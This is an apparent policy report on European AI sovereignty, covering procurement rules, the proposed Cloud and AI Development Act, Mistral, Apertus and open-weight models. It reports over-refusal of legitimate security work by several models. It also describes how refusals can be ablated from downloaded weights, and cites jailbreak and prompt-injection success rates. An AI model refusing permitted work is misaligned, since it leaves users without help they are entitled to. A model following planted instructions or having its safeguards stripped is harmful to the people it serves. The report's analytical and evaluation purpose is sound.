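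In reviewing its own work, the Commission concluded that SEAL-4 isn't relevant at present because everyone depends on foreign chips and hardware, and it suggested relaxing the level, at least temporarily. It also found that checking bidders' descriptions of themselves took a lot of effort. Buyers with fewer staff, such as cities or small ministries, will find this even harder.

AI is a small part of the framework. The data and AI objective has four factors. Three concern encryption keys, records of access and deletion, and the location of storage and processing. The fourth is the extent to which AI models are "developed, trained, hosted, and governed under EU control." If the four counted equally, that factor would make up 2.5% of the total score, half as much as environmental sustainability.

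The framework is also a poor measure of a ministry's authority over a model's behavior. "Governed under EU control" could be stretched to include the power to change what a model refuses, and the framework mentions the autonomy that customers "retain over AI capabilities," but the guidance assesses AI by origin. SEAL-2 requires control of the data, and SEAL-3 requires AI designed in the EU. A French company's model that no ministry can adjust would rate higher than an American open-weight model that the ministry has retrained. A US model may not even lower the bidder's level, because the levels depend mainly on the services that the buyer calls critical. The guidance lists computing, storage, networks, security and login systems as the minimum, and leaves it to the buyer to add AI.

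### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On June 3, 2026, the Commission proposed making this approach law for public bodies across the EU. Nine days later, the US order against Anthropic brought the proposal more publicity than any campaign could have, according to Mondaq. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on the text, and the law would apply a year after it enters into force.

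The Act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. Public bodies would have to buy at least level 1. Member states and EU institutions would assess which of their activities are relevant to public order, and those would need level 2, 3 or 4. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects that defense and national security work may end up at level 4, and notes that the proposal doesn't exclude non-EU providers outright.

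The numbers look like the SEAL numbers, but the two scales don't match:

| Level | 2025 purchasing framework | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-EU companies control the service under non-EU law | Does not exist |
| 1 | EU law applies but is hard to enforce; non-EU companies keep exclusive control | Provider, equipment and data are in the EU; the provider assesses itself |
| 2 | Foreign control is indirect; the service can run on without updates | Staff and support are in the EU too; a foreign-owned provider must show that its home country can't read data or disrupt the service; outside auditors check |
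| 3 | Foreign control is marginal | No foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country; staff are EU citizens |
| 4 | Complete EU control | No foreign control of the provider or of the design and development of its software |

Level 1 would change little for US companies, which already have European subsidiaries and data centers. Level 2 is much stricter than SEAL-2. The European Commission's criteria, listed in an annex, require a foreign-owned provider to show that it has prevented any disruption by a third country, and that its owner can't make it apply foreign sanctions unless EU or national law recognizes them. It's hard to see how Microsoft or Amazon could prove this after the events in The Hague. They might do so by handing operations to a European company, which is probably what the Commission wants.

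Article 18 would let the Commission admit companies from approved countries to level 3. To be approved, a country must open its public cloud contracts to Europeans, and it must have no measures that compel a provider to degrade or disrupt its service or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. Commerce's letter to Anthropic was such a measure, so on a plain reading the United States doesn't qualify. But the Commission would decide, and it would be under heavy trade pressure to read the article generously.

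The annex doesn't say whether an AI model counts as part of the cloud service. A lab that has a direct contract with the cloud company and helps deliver the service looks like a subcontractor, so from level 2 up, its staff and equipment for that service would have to be in the EU. If the model is a licensed software component, the cloud company would have to block any remote feature that could "materially tamper with or disrupt" the system, and keep a plan for switching to an alternative if a foreign government imposes restrictions. Read strictly, the blocking requirement would rule out a model that its developer can switch off from California. It might also rule out classifiers that the developer can retune at will, as Anthropic does with those on Fable 5.

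At level 4, no foreign company may hold effective control over a component, including influence over its technical evolution, maintenance priorities and long-term continuity. If models count as software, this would exclude every closed US model. It could also exclude Llama, because Meta decides what the next version will be like, even though a ministry can run and retrain its copy of the current version without Meta.

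These provisions come closer to addressing model behavior than anything in the 2025 framework, but they still concern who can change or stop a service. No criterion at any level covers what a model refuses, how much notice a customer gets before the model's safeguards change, or whether the customer can have them adjusted. Where the annex mentions AI directly, its purpose is to stop foreign companies from training their systems on public bodies' data. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* quotes an official who described the aim similarly, as keeping the most critical and sensitive data in Europe.

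Neither the AI Act nor the Commission's new proposal would help a ministry whose supplier tightened a model's filter overnight. The proposal covers who owns and operates the cloud. The case for leaving out model behavior is fair, since it would make little sense to mark a cloud company down for limits it doesn't write, and the EU already has a law on AI models. But that law, the AI Act, covers whether a model is safe enough to sell, and the Commission writes in its explanation of the proposal that the Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty."

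The US government's June directive on national security systems already has rules on both disabling an AI system and changing it without approval. The EU proposal deals fairly well with disabling. The Commission could add a rule on changes later without a new law, since the proposal would let it amend the levels by delegated act, subject to a veto by the Parliament or the Council. The Commission would also have to review the levels at least every 18 months.

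Public buyers don't need to wait for that. The Commission's guidance lets them adjust the points awarded for each answer, and a ministry can add its own questions to a tender. It could ask bidders whether they hold a complete copy of the model, how long the model would run without the developer, and how many days' warning the ministry would get before the model's refusals change.

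## Mistral and the idea of a national champion

A national champion is a domestic company that a state backs to avoid relying on foreign suppliers. In AI the usual candidate is Mistral, which Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, founded in 2023 with two other French researchers. The US order of June 2026 gave Mistral's supporters their best argument. The US government has far less power over a French company than over Anthropic, and a French ministry can sue a supplier in Paris in a French court.

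According to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, choosing Mistral gives the French defense ministry more control over "model behavior" as well as data and security.

French ownership doesn't by itself let a ministry decide what a model refuses. For that, the ministry needs a copy that runs without the supplier, the right to retrain it, and staff who know how. It also needs either a say over the next version or a willingness to go without it. The model must be good enough that officials don't go back to ChatGPT. State money can help with quality, but the rest depends mostly on contracts and licenses, which a foreign supplier could also offer.

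### Who owns Mistral and who supplies it

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round together with the American firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission set up the roughly €5 billion Scaleup fund so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, had led the previous round a year earlier, which left it with about 11% of the company.

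According to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the other investors include the American venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, the chipmaker Nvidia, and funds managed by BlackRock. Public money came from the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Luxembourg, and the Belgian state-owned bank Belfius. Mistral did not publish the size of any investor's stake. The whole September round can have bought only about 14% of the company, so no new investor is close to control, although minority shareholders sometimes hold undisclosed vetoes.

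Mistral is small next to the US labs. Its annualized revenue passed $400 million in early 2026, and in May defense made up 10 to 15% of revenue, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). At the early-2026 rate, that is about $40 million to $60 million a year. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon over a contract worth up to $200 million. Mistral would find it much harder to refuse the French army, and that difficulty may be the best practical argument for a national champion.

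Like the European cloud operators, Mistral depends on American chips, so a US export ban would hurt it when it needed to expand. RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* reports that Mistral trained its newest model on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centers and planned another site at Les Ulis, south of Paris, for the second half of 2026. Mistral also sells its models through Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Customers who want to avoid US companies can use a European service that Mistral runs without other digital providers.

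### How close Mistral Large 4 comes to the best US models

Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on October 6 and released the weights at the end of the month. The model has a trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are active at a time. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company was pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

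*Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, part of Mistral's own launch material, gives the clearest measure of the gap with US models. Surge, a company that supplies human evaluations, had people compare pairs of coding answers without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred Large 4 to three leading Chinese open-weight models in 56 to 64% of cases, but to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in only 22%. Anthropic also sells a stronger line, Fable, so the gap with the best US models is probably larger.

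Large 4 does well against other open-weight models but isn't clearly ahead. It scored 48% on an independent index of coding agents, effectively level with China's GLM-5.3, while using 47% fewer tokens per task. It scored 51% on a companion index for finding and repairing security flaws, behind two Chinese models at 56% and 57%. Mistral describes Large 4 as leading open-weight models in defensive security, which is hard to reconcile with the chart in the same announcement.

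In one cybersecurity test, a model must reproduce a known flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* reports that the preview version of Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. The result shows very little about relative skill, but it does show that a weaker model that does the task can be more useful to a ministry checking its own software than a stronger model that refuses.

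Mistral doesn't release all its models openly. The Medium model that the French administration tried out in 2025 was proprietary. Large 4's predecessor came under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows almost any use and modification, but Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) noted that three days after the Large 4 preview began, the company's documentation still listed the model's license as "coming soon." A ministry should therefore read the terms that came with the weights before building on them. Large 4's size is another obstacle. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about a terabyte, which is most of the memory in a server with eight top-end AI chips.

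### What French public bodies have bought

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces signed its first accord with Mistral in March 2025. It covered joint research, including on robotics and on models small enough to build into equipment. It also covered turning some of the results into military products. A three-year framework agreement followed in December 2025. All the armed services can use it, as can public bodies under the ministry, such as the aerospace research agency ONERA. The price is secret. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, oversees the agreement.

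The models run on France's own infrastructure, and Mistral adapts them to defense data, as Marchandon (2026) reported in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. Army Recognition expects the first uses to be staff work, such as summarizing reports, translating manuals and searching maintenance records.

Mensch lets customers decide which uses are acceptable. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he told AFP in May, arguing that a defense ministry has more legitimacy to make them than a supplier does. AFP noted that Mistral's smaller models could be built into drones and other weapons. The French ministry has therefore got the freedom that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic, apparently without a dispute.

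That freedom covers uses, but it doesn't settle who can change a refusal that Mistral trained into the model. If Claude Gov refused a legitimate request, the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic for a new version. The French ministry is in a similar position as long as Mistral's engineers do the adapting, though they have every reason to agree. The ministry could avoid asking only if it had the right to retrain the models itself, and the published accounts of the agreement don't mention such a right. This may matter less for Large 4, because its weights are open.

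The civilian contracts give the state less control. In November 2025 the economy ministry and DINUM, the government's digital directorate, agreed to test Mistral's proprietary models in state software until June 2026. The models ran on a dedicated, SecNumCloud-certified cloud run by the French company Outscale. The French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) required DINUM to provide a chat assistant by the end of 2025 and capped the economy ministry's contribution at €129,849.19. It has detailed rules on invoices but none on what the models should refuse to do, and it leaves the technical requirements to a separate project agreement.

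The Caisse des Dépôts, a state-owned financial group, made a larger purchase in May 2026, buying 40,000 Mistral licenses for 19 subsidiaries with an option to increase this to 100,000, according to *CDC Partners with Mistral AI* (Torregano, 2026).

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who can retrain it | Who decides which uses are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces agreement | France's own infrastructure | Mistral; the ministry too, if its contract allows | The ministry |
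| State chat assistant, 2025–26 | Dedicated cloud with Outscale | Mistral | Probably the state |
| Mistral's own platform | Mistral's data centers | Mistral | Mistral |
| Large 4, downloaded | The user's machines | The user, within the license | The user, within the license |

### Mistral's rules for its users

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) is quite strict on the company's own platform. It bars users from generating content related to "weapons development, military and warfare," or to operating critical infrastructure in energy, transport and water. Read literally, this would stop a water authority from using the chat app to plan maintenance. The policy also forbids professional advice on law, medicine or investment without proper qualifications.

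Most of these rules stop applying when the model leaves Mistral's platform. The policy doesn't cover models that run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, or any open-source models. That explains how Mistral can ban military content and still sell to the armies of France, Singapore and Luxembourg. Mistral hosts the Mistral models that Commission officials can use in GPT@EC, so the ban probably applies to those officials unless the Commission negotiated an exception.

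Mistral can rewrite the policy whenever it likes. It changed the text twice in 2026 but left the prohibitions unchanged. According to the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, a June update replaced a promise to "investigate promptly" reports of abuse with one to take the necessary measures as soon as possible, and a September update only reorganized the page.

Customers who run Mistral's commercial products themselves sign different terms. Under the standard version that Mistral AI (2026) published in March, the company may audit a customer once a year with ten business days' notice, including access to premises and computers, and may order the destruction of unauthorized copies. The audits cover licenses and payments, not what the customer asks the model. The French army has presumably negotiated other terms, since few armies would let a supplier's auditor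 into a classified network, but a town hall probably couldn't negotiate such changes.

A public body that switches from a US lab to Mistral gets a supplier under French and EU law, but it usually still depends on a private company's decisions. Public bodies outside France gain even less, because a Polish or Danish ministry has no special influence over a company that the French government champions. Stanciuc noted in June that critics in other EU countries consider one national champion a weak basis for a continent's policy.

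### How well Mistral's safeguards work

Independent tests have mostly found Mistral's safeguards weaker than those of the leading US labs. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (May 2026), the most direct comparison, tested how often four models could be tricked into giving harmful answers, as judged by human raters. Attacks succeeded in 41.2% of trials against Mistral's Pixtral Large, which handles images as well as text, 33.4% against the Chinese model Qwen Omni, 14.7% against GPT-5 and 11.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

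The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mistral because Pixtral Large dates from 2024 and both American models from 2025. But the researchers found the same ranking in the previous generation of models, so age doesn't fully explain the result. The result also fits the Polish-led study in which Mistral's small Nemo model gave more harmful answers than any other popular open model tested.

Mistral reports much better figures for Large 4, which refused 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests drawn from three public test sets, compared with 94% for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is encouraging, since the model also accepts defensive work that Claude declines. But Mistral ran the test itself, on requests that developers have had time to train against. The figure also doesn't apply once someone downloads the weights and trains the refusals away. A government that values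 open weights because it can use and modify the model freely has to accept that criminals can do the same.

During the October preview, Mistral gave selected partners and state authorities a version with "reduced moderation" and stronger cyber abilities. Anthropic does much the same with Mythos, and each company picks who qualifies. But Mistral's control over access largely ended within weeks, when anyone could download the model.

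European governments also worry about problems that safeguards against dangerous requests don't cover, such as propaganda. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested four Mistral models and judged all of them likely to use Russian propaganda in their answers, according to Euronews' *Europe's AI champion Mistral found to be spreading Russian propaganda* (2026). Even a Baltic ministry that supports digital sovereignty would have good reason to prefer an American model that did better on such a test.

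Large 4 very probably counts as a model with systemic risk under the AI Act. If each of the 3,800 processors did about 10^15 useful calculations a second, roughly 40% of its maximum, together they would pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations in about a month. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, Mistral has to write a safety framework for the AI Office, but it need publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risks. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Mistral promised to publish such a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, but it missed that deadline.

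Mensch's public comments don't suggest great concern about the worst risks. He told AFP that there was "absolutely no sense" in the idea of a very advanced AI running amok, because Mistral always deploys its models "in environments where we can unplug them." That argument became weaker once the company released its largest model for download, because Mistral can't unplug copies that other people run.

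### Do states go easier on companies they sponsor?

The suspicion goes back to the negotiations over the AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT and proposed codes of conduct without immediate penalties. Mensch argued publicly that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, also campaigned for lighter rules.

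The campaign only partly worked. The Act kept binding duties for all providers, with some exemptions for open models. In February 2024, weeks after the member states had approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. This angered several members of the European Parliament, who had heard for months that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from US companies. The investment was small, but the deal made that argument less credible. Mistral later joined calls to delay parts of the Act, then signed the full Code of Practice in the same month.

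France now invests in Mistral through Bpifrance, buys its products, and speaks for it in Brussels. The European Commission also has a conflict of interest. Its AI Office may have to investigate Mistral, restrict its models or fine it, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Commission created, would lose money if the office did so.

The reply is that the people who enforce the law aren't the people who invest. A private firm, EQT, manages the fund, and the French government has no power over the AI Office. Mistral's competitors can also challenge a biased decision in court. Every government with a strong AI industry has the same problem. The US government speaks up in Europe for American labs while it decides whether their new models are safe.

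These safeguards help, but they work better against open favoritism than against a failure to investigate. There is no public evidence that the AI Office has treated Mistral gently, and so far it has fined no one. If the office starts evaluating models, that will be a fair test of whether it favors Mistral. Given the results for Pixtral, Large 4 should be among the first models it evaluates.

### Aleph Alpha, the German champion

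Germany's candidate was Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, which trained its own language models and sold them to public administrations and industry. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding from a group that included SAP, Bosch and the Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl. Much of that was research money and promised orders rather than investment in shares. Aleph Alpha also signed the Code of Practice, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki.

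Within a year, Aleph Alpha had stopped competing to build the largest models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said in 2024 that having a European language model wasn't enough of a business. The company turned to software that lets customers run and control whichever models they choose. In September 2025 SAP, one of its backers, announced the service that is meant to bring OpenAI's models to German ministries. In April 2026 Aleph Alpha agreed to merge with Cohere, a much larger Canadian AI company, and the Schwarz Group backed the deal with new funding.

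Supporters of national champions can fairly answer that Germany spent too little. Mistral raised about six times Aleph Alpha's headline sum in a single round and has a model that competes with the best open ones. But the German case also shows that patriotic shareholders don't oblige a champion to keep making models. SAP acted as a business would when it saw that customers wanted GPT. Aleph Alpha's second strategy may also have been better for public authorities than its first, because a ministry that can easily swap models is less exposed to any one supplier's refusals.

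### What a foreign takeover would change

A sale of Mistral is plausible. Apple executives reportedly discussed buying the company in 2025, and its venture investors will eventually want a return on their investment. Mensch has said that Mistral is not for sale and that he would prefer to list it on the stock market.

French law gives the government strong powers to block foreign takeovers. A foreign takeover of a company in a sensitive field, such as defense or AI research, needs the economy minister's approval. Investors from outside the EU need approval once they pass 25% of the votes in an unlisted company. The minister can refuse, or attach conditions about where research takes place and who handles sensitive contracts. France used this power in 2020 to stop an American company from buying Photonis, which makes night-vision components for the military.

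If a minister let a US company buy Mistral, the effects would differ by contract. A ministry that had downloaded an open model could keep running and retraining it, because the Apache license is irrevocable. The armed forces would keep the models already on their machines but would rely on an American-owned company to adapt the next ones, and the US government could order that company to stop. Users of Mistral's own platform would be in the same position as Anthropic's customers were in June.

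The new owner could also change the rules for customers who run the commercial products themselves. The standard terms allow Mistral to change them with 30 days' notice. A customer who objects keeps the old terms for at most a year and gets no new products during that time.

If Mistral were sold, other European governments would have to rely on France to defend their interests. The French minister would consider France's contracts first, and might accept a sale that protected the French army but left a Belgian ministry with an American supplier. A ministry can reduce that risk by requiring in its contract that Mistral hand over the weights and training code of the ministry's adapted model if the company is sold. Such a clause could not oblige the new owner to keep publishing weights, but the French government could make that a condition of approving the sale.

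## Publicly funded models, open-weight models and computing power

A public body can also replace a US model with one it builds itself, or with an open-weight model it downloads and changes. A US company could not buy a public university as it might buy Mistral, so a publicly built model carries little risk of a foreign takeover. The institution that builds the model also writes the principles it should follow. Switzerland has done this most thoroughly, with its Apertus model.

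### How Switzerland built Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team published the weights, training data, code and recipe, so outsiders can retrace how it made the model. Mistral and Meta publish only the weights of their open models.

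Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues report in *Apertus* (2025) that the training data contained 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it non-English. The team used only openly available data and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, applying those opt-outs to older copies of the web too. It also removed personal information and used a training method that keeps the model from memorizing passages word for word.

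Training the larger model took 6.74 × 10^24 calculations, about two thirds of the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. For version 1.5, released in July 2026, the larger model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens, which probably brings the total to about 7.6 × 10^24, still below the threshold. The original run used around 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, this would cost a government without its own supercomputer $12 million to $18 million, excluding salaries and failed attempts.

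### Whose principles does Apertus follow?

The researchers drafted a charter of 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. Its aims include preventing harm, keeping humans in control and supporting fair collective decisions. The team first called it the Swiss AI Charter and later renamed it the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

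The team then asked 163 Swiss residents whether AI chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, average agreement was 97.3%, and the lowest for any article was 92.6%. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the respondents reacted to a finished text and few people would object to "preventing harm" in the abstract. They also ranked collective decision-making, perhaps the most distinctively Swiss article, among the less important. Still, no US lab is known to have asked Swiss residents about its principles, and the Swiss team planned to open the charter to wider participation.

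For version 1.0, the team used Qwen3-32B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to train Apertus to follow the charter. Qwen first picked out the prompts on which a good answer depends on political or moral views. It agreed with human volunteers 73% of the time, though the volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the items. Qwen then scored candidate answers from 1 to 9 against the whole charter, and the team trained Apertus to favor the answers with high scores.

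*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method. Apertus answers a prompt, and a newer Qwen model reads the answer alongside the charter and suggests improvements. Training then moves Apertus toward the answer it would have given if it had seen those suggestions. This stage used 8,354 prompts and took two hours on 128 chips, which would cost well under $1,000 to rent, so once a model exists, a government can adjust its principles very cheaply.

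The Swiss team therefore relied on a Chinese model, Qwen, to interpret its charter. This is a weakness because a judge's own leanings can affect its scores, and the Qwen model that Bladon and Bent studied had moved sharply in China's favor during its later training. The team tested whether the version 1.0 judge could tell good answers from deliberately spoiled ones, but that doesn't check for political slant. It also tried having Apertus criticize its own answers. The result followed the charter better, but mathematics scores fell by about 3%, so the team kept Qwen. A government that cared more about independence than mathematics scores could choose self-criticism instead.

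The larger version 1.5 model skipped the charter stage because the stage seemed to damage its performance in mathematics, a problem the team later traced to a configuration error. On a set of requests that look harmful but mostly aren't, the larger model refused 2.9% before the final rounds of training and 67.6% afterwards. Xu and colleagues warn that some of these requests do deserve a refusal. The charter stage can't have caused the rise, since the model skipped it. Most of the rise came from general preference training, in which Qwen models scored answers to prompts collected by an American institute, judging qualities such as helpfulness.

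A ministry using Apertus for a security audit might therefore meet more refusals than the model's developers intended. Because the training data and intermediate versions are public, the ministry can at least find out why and return to an earlier version that refuses less, which customers of a closed model cannot do.

Apertus also has fewer external safeguards than a commercial service. The Swiss AI Initiative's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, says that users get no output filter, so a ministry has to supply its own. The card also advises users to download new weights every six months, partly because the team handles requests to delete personal data by updating the model. A ministry that keeps a fixed copy for stability would miss those deletions.

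### How well Apertus performs

Apertus is well behind the best models of its size. On a standard test of general knowledge, the larger version 1.0 model scored 69.6%, against 87.5% for Meta's Llama 3.3, which has the same number of parameters. Version 1.5 has nearly caught up with Llama 3.3 in using software tools (70.1% against 71.6%), but it still makes up facts. When asked short factual questions without documents to consult, the larger model got 23.3% right and 59.6% wrong, and declined the rest.

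Imanol Schlag, who leads the project with two EPFL professors, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models." It suits jobs where the data must stay in-house. The canton of Ticino uses it on its own systems to translate sensitive government documents. Ibrahim reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) that the migration office benefits most because it handles personal documents in many languages. The team knows of at least 70 outside deployments, a better indication of use than Apertus's four million downloads, many of which may never have led to a deployment.

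### OpenEuroLLM and GPT-NL

In the EU's OpenEuroLLM project, about 20 universities, companies and computing centers are building open models for all the EU's official languages. It began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, a little over half of it from the EU. By March 2026 it had trained small test models of 2 billion parameters, mainly to work out how much text to use in each language. OpenEuroLLM (2026) planned to release an 8-billion-parameter model "by next summer" and a larger one after that. The project had secured time on four European public supercomputers but said it would need more.

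*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) presents a larger model from a separate European project. It has 22 billion parameters, covers all 24 official EU languages and does about as well as other models of its size. A preview version scored 65.3% on a knowledge test, compared with 69.6% for Apertus.

The Dutch project GPT-NL has a narrower aim. TNO, a public research organization, leads it with €13.5 million in public funding. The model has 26 billion parameters, and TNO (2026) lists its main tasks as summarizing, simplifying text and answering questions from supplied documents. TNO didn't scrape the web without permission, and media companies that contribute text receive a share of the license income.

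By February 2026 the first customers were testing GPT-NL on their own machines, according to TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026). The interior ministry is leading tests within government, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026). In early results, GPT-NL summarized better than older models such as GPT-3, Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports. That is a modest result, because GPT-3 dates from 2020. The project's founder told the Dutch outlet IO+ that the goal was something like GPT-3.5, which would put it "a few years behind."

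The budgets explain much of this. OpenEuroLLM and GPT-NL together cost about €51 million, less than 2% of what Mistral raised in September 2026. GPT-NL can still be useful if it summarizes Dutch case files reliably, and a model with such a narrow use will seldom get requests that raise hard questions about safety limits. But neither project gives a government a general-purpose substitute for Claude or GPT.

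### Adapting an open-weight model

Most governments will find it more practical to start from a strong model that somebody else has paid for. The European Commission's translation department did this with Mixtral. A government can change a downloaded model in several ways, which differ greatly in effort:

| Method | What it changes | What it leaves in place | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and a document search | Tone, sources and scope | The trained refusals | Days |
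| A separate screening program | Adds blocks on requests or answers | The trained refusals | Weeks |
| Stripping out refusals | Removes most refusals at once | Knowledge and political slant | Hours |
| Further training on chosen examples | Which requests the model refuses, its style and terminology | Most of what it knows | Tens of thousands of examples |
| Continued training on large amounts of text | Knowledge, languages, new kinds of input | The basic design and much of the original knowledge | Trillions of tokens, for Apertus 1.5 |

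Anyone with a model's weights can easily remove its refusals. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds largely to one direction in its internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. Someone with the weights can find that direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests, and delete it. The Apertus team did this to its own release candidates and gave the altered versions to outside testers. It reasoned that anyone could do the same after release, so testing should measure how much help the model could give with weapons or abuse without its refusals. The team concluded that the main defense against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability.

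That defense disappears as open models improve. A ministry that wants to remove a model's safety limits for security work should do so on an isolated machine and keep the modified model there, because it would be as useful to a criminal as to the ministry.

A government that adopts an open-weight model takes on any license restrictions and gaps in its knowledge, as well as its refusals. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and many of Alibaba's Qwen models come under permissive licenses, while Meta's license for its multimodal Llama models, starting with version 3.2, grants no rights to companies based in the EU or people who live there. The European Parliament, which plans to run Llama, would need to check which version it is using. If the developer left material out of the training data, no instruction can restore the missing knowledge. Heavy retraining can also change the government's legal status under the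 AI Act, though few adaptations come close to that point.

### What evaluators found in Chinese models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family on the platform Hugging Face, according to RUSI. Singapore's national AI program builds on Qwen, and also made a version based on Apertus. European governments have been warier, partly because they tend to conflate the risk of sending data to China with the risk of what the developer trained into the model. Prompts typed into a Chinese company's app may go to servers in China, which is why Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025. If a ministry runs a downloaded copy on its own server, the prompts stay there and only the second risk remains.

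The US government's testing unit, CAISI, published the best-known evaluation in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their material. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

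The unit belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad and used the results to argue against foreign models. The findings should therefore carry less weight until others repeat them, but they are specific enough to check. The agent result matters most for governments, because an assistant that reads incoming email will eventually read an attacker's message.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious security flaws in about 19% of cases. The figure rose to about 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. An ordinary test of coding ability would miss it, and to detect it a government would have to know which subjects to include in its tests.

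Not all Chinese models have weak safeguards. The Apertus team tested several models with harmful requests, some of which included human-written tricks. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5 complied with 1.6% of the requests, compared with 29.1% for Apertus 1.5 and 39.2% for Llama 3.3. A government choosing a model would do better to test each candidate than to decide by country of origin.

Developers can also remove political censorship by retraining a model, at least partly. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity collected about 40,000 prompts on some 300 subjects that Chinese models avoid, and used them to retrain DeepSeek's R1 to answer. This worked on the subjects that Perplexity had listed. A developer can't list censored subjects it doesn't know about, which is the best argument for starting from a model whose training data is public. The remaining risk is small for a translation service,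 but it probably rules out a Chinese model for a system that briefs diplomats on Taiwan or the South China Sea.

### The gigafactories

European governments that want to train larger models need more computing power than most public centers have. To provide it, the EU plans to build "gigafactories," data centers with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin that Europe plans seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*.

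The plan has grown since February 2025, when the Commission announced €20 billion for four or five sites, but it is behind schedule. By June 2025, 76 groups had expressed interest. The Commission hoped to open the formal competition by the end of that year but missed that date. Since a data center of this size normally takes at least a year or two to build after the contracts are signed, the gigafactories are unlikely to train a major model before 2028.

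Meta, which develops Llama and publishes its accounts, reported capital spending of about $72 billion for 2025. At $1.15 to the euro, €30 billion is about $35 billion, or roughly half that amount. If Europe spreads the money over four years, it will spend about an eighth of Meta's 2025 figure each year. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because Meta's data centers also run its social networks and advertising, but Meta is only one of several American companies spending on this scale.

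The same money would buy much more computing power than European developers have used so far. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips, and one gigafactory would have about 26 times as many. In principle, it could supply the 6 million chip-hours used for the first Apertus training run in two and a half days. Whether a public project gets that time depends on who controls the machines. The Commission expects private investors to pay most of the construction cost, and they will want paying customers. Switzerland already faces this question on a smaller scale. Apertus uses a significant share of the country's public AI computing power, and its developers acknowledge that the allocation is debated.

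*How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, reports that critics doubt whether public computing is sufficient, timely and suited to demand. It also finds that foreign investors finance most of Europe's new AI data centers, with Americans providing the largest share. Control over such a facility depends on the terms each member state negotiates, so governments that want computing time reserved for public models should write that into the contract before construction starts.

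### American chips and the November 2026 rule

Neither the gigafactories nor a public model would end Europe's reliance on American hardware. Blablová and colleagues found Nvidia's chips in nearly every European AI infrastructure project, and the EU's public supercomputers run on American and Japanese systems. Switzerland's public model, Apertus, was trained on Nvidia chips in a supercomputer from the American company HPE.

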